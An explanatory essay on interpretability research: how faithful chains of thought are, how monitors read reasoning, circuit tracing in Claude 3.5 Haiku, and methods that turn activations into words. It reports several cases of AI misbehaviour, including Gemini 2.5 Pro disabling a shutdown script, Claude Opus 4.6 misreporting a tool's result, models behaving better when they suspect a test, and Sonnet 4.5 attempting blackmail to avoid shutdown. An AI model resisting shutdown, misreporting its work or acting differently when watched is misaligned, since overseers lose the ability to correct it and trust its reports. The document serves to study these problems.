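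They also argue that researchers rely on chains of thought too readily. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject and found that 217 based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning accurately described the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. These counts depend on how the papers are classified. The first version, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), reported 244 out of 1,000. For autonomous systems, it reported 17 of 27 papers, while the revision reports 14 of 37.

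The main reply is that when a problem is too hard for a model to solve silently, the text has to carry part of the computation, as Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025. A model that can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in a single pass has to write down partial results, and if one of them is wrong, the final answer will be too. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, took a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. METR concluded from its experiments that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice.

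This is a good argument against the view that written reasoning is only decoration. It also fits the medical results, where the models did not need the text. Anthropic accepts that its own questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to hide how it reached its answer.

The reply covers only influences that a model has to write out in order to use, however hard the question is. A plan with twenty steps probably has to appear in the text, but a prejudice that tips the choice between two job applicants doesn't, because it takes no working out. Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions is consistent with this, since a hint that gives away the answer makes a hard question easy by leaving the model only a letter to copy. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) concedes that even where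 researchers have selected cases in which the reasoning contributes to the answer, the model may be using other processes that it does not write down.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and accept that on some complex tasks the text may be more involved in producing the answer. The text can be useful for monitoring if it reveals one suspicious fact, even if it fails as an explanation because it omits the fact that decided the answer.

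### Models that need to write less

How much reasoning a model has to write depends on how much it can do silently, which varies between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests where a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and answers a question about what the first model did. In one type of test, researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the addition changed the answer. In others, it has to identify the steps the first model took to solve a problem, or determine whether that model cheated on a programming task.

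The score combines two rates:

score = (share of real cases that the monitor detects) × (share of other cases that it correctly clears)

A monitor that detects 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none.

Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the overall difference was because Astra wrote shorter, less informative reasoning and more often wrote almost none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer passages of equal length. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have both less tendency and less need to put its reasoning into words.

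Even long reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. In "Patient Opinion", a test on health questions, information that the researchers added shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning, long or short, gave what looked like an independent argument for them. Turpin and colleagues found the same omission in 2023. However, Astra's final answers in that test acknowledged the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so someone who read only the answers would have learned more from Astra, the newer model.

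If Astra needs to write less, we would expect that from the argument that hard problems force a model to reason in text. The argument still holds for problems Astra can't solve silently, but there are presumably fewer of them than there were for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who has shown that one model relies on its written reasoning to do a task would have to repeat the test on the next model. Researchers can recover the newer model's unwritten reasoning only from its activations.

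## Tracing the computation inside the network

A model's activations include everything that led to its next token, but only as lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for working parts in those numbers and tries to show how they affect one another. Its explanations belong at Marr's algorithmic level, between a developer's general description and the complete numerical trace. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that such an explanation should identify the causes of a behaviour and so show how to change it. For the spider question, it would show whether the model formed an internal state for "spider" and whether altering that state would change the "8".

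In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for explaining single answers in this way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

### Building an attribution graph

Neurons, the units that each compute a single number, are hard to interpret individually because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

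Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to compute what the neurons compute using parts that are easier to name, called features. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons that processes the numbers at each position separately. The transcoder takes the same numbers as input and is trained to reproduce the block's output, with penalties for errors and for using many features at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. For example, one feature might stand for Texas and another for numbers ending in 6.

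The researchers replace Haiku's neurons with the features to build a "replacement model", which reproduces Haiku imperfectly. For each prompt, they copy Haiku's attention weights and add terms that correct the differences. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

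effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

Feature t becomes active if the effects on it add up to more than its threshold. In an invented example, t has a threshold of 4, a feature for "ends in 6" adds 3, and a feature for "ends in 9" adds 2. Neither feature is enough alone, but together they add 5 and activate t.

An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the features, the correction terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

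The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features' contributions inside Haiku itself. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also has arrows directly from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use a memorised shortcut as well as the two-step route. A model could likewise reach "8" both through "spider" and directly from "webs" and "legs".

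### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

When the prompt is "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph begins with features for each number's exact value, last digit and approximate size. One path then estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit:

| Step | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the second number | Add something near 57 | Add a number ending in 9 |
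| Combine the two numbers | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The size features respond to ranges of numbers, so their labels are slightly inaccurate. Together, the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

The features in the middle row work like entries in an addition table. The network first needs these features for narrower combinations because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The total input to a feature is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same amount as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which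 makes 5.

Arithmetic also let the researchers check their labels for the features. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. From ordinary text, they had thought that one feature recognised any sum ending in 5, but the plot showed that it recognised 6 plus 9.

When they then suppressed Haiku's features for the final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but it was less reliable at predicting the new digit.

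The 98 does not rule out the method taught in schools, since 39 + 59 is also 98. A better reason to doubt that Haiku carries the 1 is that suppressing the last-digit features left the size features mostly intact, and vice versa, whereas in column addition the tens digit depends on whether the last digits add up to 10 or more. Even this evidence is imperfect because, as Lindsey and colleagues note, their way of intervening guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph. They therefore give more weight to changes in the model's output.

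The feature for 6 plus 9 also affects output when the text contains no explicit sum. It is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku predicts the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### The model's own account of the sum

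Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku the sum as an ordinary question and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers traced the "95" in this conversation too and found the same features as before.

The reply fully justifies the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that 95 is right. But if the graph is correct, the reply is mostly false as a description of how the network reached that answer. The only step in both accounts is combining 6 and 9.

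Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. Its training text includes many of people's explanations of column addition, which it learned to imitate, while its own method of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their choices from general beliefs about why anyone would make them. Lindsey and colleagues' interpretation is plausible, but the addition experiment does not test it.

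One addition problem in one small model cannot show that self-explanations are usually false. Mayne and colleagues found that newer models' explanations helped predict the models' answers. Those explanations described which facts about a patient or a job mattered, which may be easier to report than a method of adding that never appears in words. The addition example is also weak evidence about reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because that text can help produce the answer.

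### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these describe only a small part of what the model does.

The replacement model is one source of error. For Haiku, the transcoder's average error in reproducing the neurons' output was 21.7%, on a scale where zero is a perfect copy. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5%, and the uncorrected replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Those prompts excluded tokens that the original model predicted easily, so the match rate would presumably be higher for ordinary text.

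A correction term can affect features, but the graph does not show where it came from. In one prompt, a user uses scrambled spelling and capitals to disguise a request for malicious software. Haiku refuses, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words is a correction term, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

Copying the attention weights also prevents the graph from showing why the model attended to one word and not another. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this choice to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but leaves out how Haiku identified the correct date. The researchers later found three other features that are active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They seem to work by directing attention, which the graph does not show.

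The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer about someone it had little information about, a researcher would need to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

The interventions suggest that the graphs match the model only partly. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked every effect correctly. But when they made the same change in the real model and its replacement, the results diverged further with each layer, so short links in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

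### Convincing explanations from untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many spots that some appeared to respond by chance, and the usual analysis did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

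One of its experiments uses probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The researchers trained probes to tell from the activations of BERT, an older language model, whether sentences from film reviews were favourable. They then gave BERT new random weights 100 times and trained probes on each version. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random versions. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent opinions. Presumably, traces of words like "awful" survive a pass through random layers, and a probe can learn to pick them up.

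They propose this comparison as a standard test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks matched the trained one, the p-value would be 4/101, or about 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Some findings pass this test. BERT's middle layers contained more information about parts of speech than random networks did, and another small model's final layers contained more about where places are on a map.

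The film-review result is a strong objection to treating a successful probe as an explanation, but a weaker one to the account of 36 + 59, because a random network does not answer 95, and altering its features would not change the last digit while preserving the tens. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites work that found apparently meaningful features in random transformers using sparse autoencoders, close relatives of Anthropic's transcoders. Being able to name a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it, and the case for Haiku's two paths depends on the interventions.

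### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A trained network that does its job perfectly may have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A system could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

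The network had two inner layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that leads from input to output. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings of what its neurons were computing, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for neurons that behaved like its steps under intervention. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each, so more than one explanation of a network can evidently pass an intervention test.

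Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which would not matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. Two different algorithms also passed the tests, which is more troubling.

It is hard to say how this applies to language models, which are far larger but also learn far more tasks. The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, but training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. The problem is not confined to the smallest networks, since the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits.

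### Better interventions and more modest claims

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example in which a better choice of intervention shows how a network produces its output. Two parts, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the network still works, which suggests that A produces the output. Switching off A suggests the same about B. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one does not help.

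Now suppose the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, although an explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that mentions only A, so the correct explanation must include both. Swapping Texas for California was this kind of test. It showed that the Texas features could determine the answer, but not that the shortcut from Dallas had no effect.

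In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers repeat an analysis with different prompts and settings, report how much the explanation varies, and list every explanation the tests don't rule out instead of choosing one. Few comparisons with random networks are needed, since 20 are enough for p to fall below 0.05.

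Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should expect a single correct explanation. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these descriptions refutes the others. They apply the same reasoning to the way features split into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger transcoders tended to produce even more specialised features. Williams and colleagues see such splitting as a problem only if one assumes there is one true list of features.

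That is a good answer to disputes about the level of detail, but it does not account for the 45,543 readings, because Méloux and colleagues had fixed both the purpose and the level of the explanation. They allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour well enough to control it. This seems right for many engineering purposes. But if someone asks whether a model used an applicant's sex to reject her, the answer should not depend on which of several equally good circuits a researcher happened to find.

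### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to work out the algorithms inside a network almost completely, but in December 2025 it announced that it had given up this goal for more practical work. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), argues for judging such research by objective tasks connected to safety.

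The team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, gives several reasons. Progress had been disappointing, and methods that split activations into features still had substantial errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate when a researcher disables a part, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. The most important behaviour now often involves long reasoning, random choices between tokens and tool use. An attribution graph explains one token, so it covers only a small part of such behaviour.

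The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how closely they reproduced a model's activations. It came to think these measurements had taught it little, because nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

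The essay illustrates the new approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and hypothesized that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They had explained the behaviour, at least well enough to stop it, without examining the network's activations.

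This success does not show that looking inside the network is unnecessary, because the chain of thought happened to contain the clue. The experiments with hints showed that a chain of thought often leaves out what decided an answer. The team regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, but objects to pursuing a complete account for its own sake. It recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who can easily produce them.

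### How much detail to keep

To measure what a smaller graph leaves out, Ameisen and colleagues took the graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym, pruned it to four sizes, and gave each version a completeness score. The score is the fraction of the input to the important nodes that comes from features still in the graph.

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
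| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 of the 236 nodes worsens the result by only 0.04, while going from 55 nodes to 27 worsens it by 0.12. But even 27 nodes are too many to keep in mind at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts.

Most readers see still simpler diagrams, with a few boxes that each stand for a group of features. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. For 36 + 59, the omitted parts include features that detect that the prompt is about mathematics and others that make a number more likely as the next token.

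Whether such an omission matters depends on what the answer is being compared with. The features that favour numbers don't help explain why Haiku answered 95 rather than 98, since they support both answers, but they do help explain why it answered 95 rather than a sentence about addition. A short account can therefore be good enough if it is clear which comparison it explains and if interventions support it. The correction terms are harder to excuse. Researchers know what the uninteresting features do when they leave them out, but nobody knows what the correction terms contain, so we can't tell which questions they would help to answer.

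## Translating internal activity into words

Researchers have to name and group the parts of an attribution graph before anyone can read it. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that turn a single activation into words more directly. A natural language autoencoder writes a few paragraphs about the activation, while the Jacobian lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. Both outputs are much easier to read than a graph, which could also make a false account more convincing.

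### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

One way to judge a witness's description of a face is to have an artist draw the face from the description alone and compare the drawing with a photograph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, apply the same idea to activations, using two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a new list of numbers. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the difference between the two lists:

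L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The expression ‖h − ĥ‖² means subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the average. If that guess had an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the fraction explained would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

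An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore took snippets of ordinary text and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The reconstructions then explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Next, the researchers trained the two models together, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, and the figure rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

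The loss compares two lists of numbers, so the text between them doesn't have to be true or even readable, and could be a private code. In some early runs without Claude's summaries, the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. The summaries and a penalty on drift in the wording keep the text readable, but neither checks whether it is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. However, a description can still be wrong even if it doesn't rely on a code.

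### Why Claude answered 491 when its tool returned 492

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user would have assumed that the answer came from the tool.

The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later used that answer instead of the tool's output. At the token where Claude misreported the tool's result, the descriptions also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect. The descriptions of earlier tokens did not, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

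The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. When it gave its final answer, those features had more influence than an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's output. The graph is good evidence of where the 491 came from, but it does not confirm the references to deception.

Descriptions can also help researchers find a likely cause outside the network, such as a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message entirely in English. In one such conversation, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left untranslated, and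 then found such examples. Only retraining without those examples could prove that they caused the behaviour, but the researchers had predicted this unusual fault before they found it.

### Which parts of a description to believe

The descriptions often contain confabulations. One description, generated for a passage about Korean historical records, included a false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from many descriptions and check them against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the subject. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

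The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, although the reconstructions kept improving. A test in which the researchers deleted one claim at a time suggests why. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim about a related subject hurt it more than deleting an irrelevant one. Naming the wrong king of the right dynasty may still help the reconstructor, so training would do little to remove the mistake.

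Claims about what the model was planning or suspecting are the ones that would explain an answer. Researchers need interventions to check them, because reading the prompt can only verify claims about the prompt itself.

In one intervention, Claude completed a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation at that same point. If the description captured a real plan, this should change the rhyme.

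This worked about half the time. One new ending was "like a ferocious mouse", but others were less coherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have copied it imperfectly.

Even where the edit worked, it may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit added nothing about odd numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt,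 and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Researchers can also ask about something specific rather than wait for a description to mention it. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Developers train it on conversations where they know the answer, for example because an earlier instruction told the assistant to bring up quantum mechanics. An oracle could directly answer whether a model represented the user as Russian, but the question itself also provides a hint for guessing. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by about 10%.

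They therefore give more weight to a description that mentions Russian unprompted. But a verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a method that does not rely on a second model to write the text. Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in an activation at a middle layer. The numbers at the last layer will then change slightly too, both at that token and at later ones. A table of these effects, with an entry for every pair of earlier and later numbers, is called a Jacobian. Anthropic's researchers calculated such tables for 1,000 prompts and averaged them:

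J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer and position t′. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this average table and then by W, the fixed table that the model itself uses to score every token in its vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h))

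The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax is the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words.

In an invented example, an activation has only two numbers, 1 and 2. On average, raising the first number by 1 adds 3 to the final score of "spider" and 1 to the score of "ant", while raising the second by 1 adds 2 to "spider" and nothing to "ant". Without the rescaling, "spider" gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and "ant" gets 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, so "spider" is higher on the list.

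The averaging matters because an activation can make a word more likely in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. The average picks out activations that would tend to make the model say "spider" in many contexts, whether or not the model is about to say that word here. The list can therefore include words that appear in neither the question nor the answer.

### Replacing the spider with an ant

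In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" at the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find out whether the model uses this state, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay in the direction for "spider" and how much in the direction for "ant", then exchanged the two amounts:

h_new = h + (a_ant − a_spider) × v_spider + (a_spider − a_ant) × v_ant

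The v terms are the directions for the two words, and the a terms are the amounts. If the activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap would leave it with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, Claude's answer changed from "8" to "6".

This is strong evidence that the model reaches "8" through the concept of a spider. It may also have a memorised shortcut from "webs" and "legs" to "8", but if so, the shortcut was too weak to keep "8" as the top answer. If Claude said that it had identified a spider and recalled the number of legs, that explanation would be broadly faithful as well as plausible.

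The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", and the direction for "ant" a little of "6", so swapping the two concepts could have swapped the answers by accident. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers deliberately. If the concept swap worked only by swapping the answers, both swaps should work at the same layers, but the swap of the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier.

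On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, swaps changed the top answer as intended 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. The other cases do not show that the model skipped the step, because its internal state may not match the direction for any single word.

A related experiment tested whether the same state could serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

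### What the model can report and what it can't

The next experiment used passages in Spanish that did not name their language. The researchers gave Claude several tasks and, in each, swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
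| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, Claude still detected the inserted French sentence. Results were similar for passages in other languages. Claude evidently has two ways of using the fact that a text is in Spanish. It needs the state the lens finds in order to name the language or reason about it, but it can write Spanish without that state.

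The lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, including those where the swap had no effect. An accurate reading of an activation can therefore describe something that played no part in the answer. The listed words are candidates for an explanation, and a swap is needed to find out which of them affected the answer.

Some information appears on the list only when the model has to report it. When Claude continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens listed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". When they swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to "65" but the line breaks did not move. A correct answer to a later question therefore does not prove that the information was in a reportable form when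 the model first used it.

The researchers also tested whether Claude's reports about itself draw on these states. They told Claude that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and began its reply for it by saying it had detected one. With no concept added, Claude was most likely to name an elephant. When they added the direction for "lightning" to the activations at the user's message, it named lightning. It named the added concept in most trials. Unlike most tests of self-explanations, this one involved a known internal cause, so it gives better evidence that a report can depend on the model's internal state and not just on what would sound reasonable.

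These reports depend on a small part of the activation. The researchers split Claude's representation of each concept into a part made up of the lens's word directions, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the first part brought the new concept into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

They then deleted the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words that Claude was about to say. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage. It performed well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries and sonnets, and it got almost none of the two-step questions right under the heaviest deletion. It coped much better with mathematics problems when it wrote out its working, which fits the argument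 that a written chain of thought can carry part of a computation.

The model can therefore put some of what produces an answer into words, but much of it is not in a form it can report. Claude can in principle explain its "8" truthfully. To explain why it broke a line after a particular word, it would have to draw on something else, such as general knowledge about line widths. The word directions account for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations, but a small part of an activation can have a large influence, so this figure does not measure the share of an answer's causes that Claude can report.

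A single calculation can involve both kinds of processing. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. A model could presumably report the intermediate results correctly but be unable to report how it added 4 and 17. That would help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when the graph showed it adding by another method.

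The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment, make the same connection in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, though they add that the evidence for it is not yet sufficient. They write that people can observe their own thinking mostly when it is slow and step-by-step, and often make up an account of the rest. In their theory, specialised brain processes run without awareness, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of these processes at once. They see close parallels in Claude, where a small set of reportable states feeds many different computations.

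Dehaene and Naccache also point out differences between the brain and Claude. Activity in the brain circulates and sustains itself, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Their theory also predicts neurons specialised for broadcasting, which Claude does not have. Anthropic's paper takes no position on whether any of this makes Claude conscious, and the results of the swaps do not depend on the answer. The commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), which also includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights.

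### Things a model could say but doesn't

A model does not always mention what it could report. Safety researchers worry that models may behave better when they recognise a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They treat this rate as a way to compare evaluations, not as a measure of how strongly the model suspects a test.

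The Jacobian lens made it possible to test whether a model's suspicion that a scenario is fictional affects what it does. In one such scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the prompt, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it did so in 13 after researchers deleted the internal directions corresponding to those words. The suspicion was therefore one reason the model behaved well, but it can't have been the main one, because the model still refused in 93% of the runs without it.

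### One word at a time

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. The lens also doesn't show how the model relates the concepts in a list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". The researchers could make no sense of some lists, and the lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers. They don't know whether those layers contain nothing reportable or the lens fails to detect what is there.

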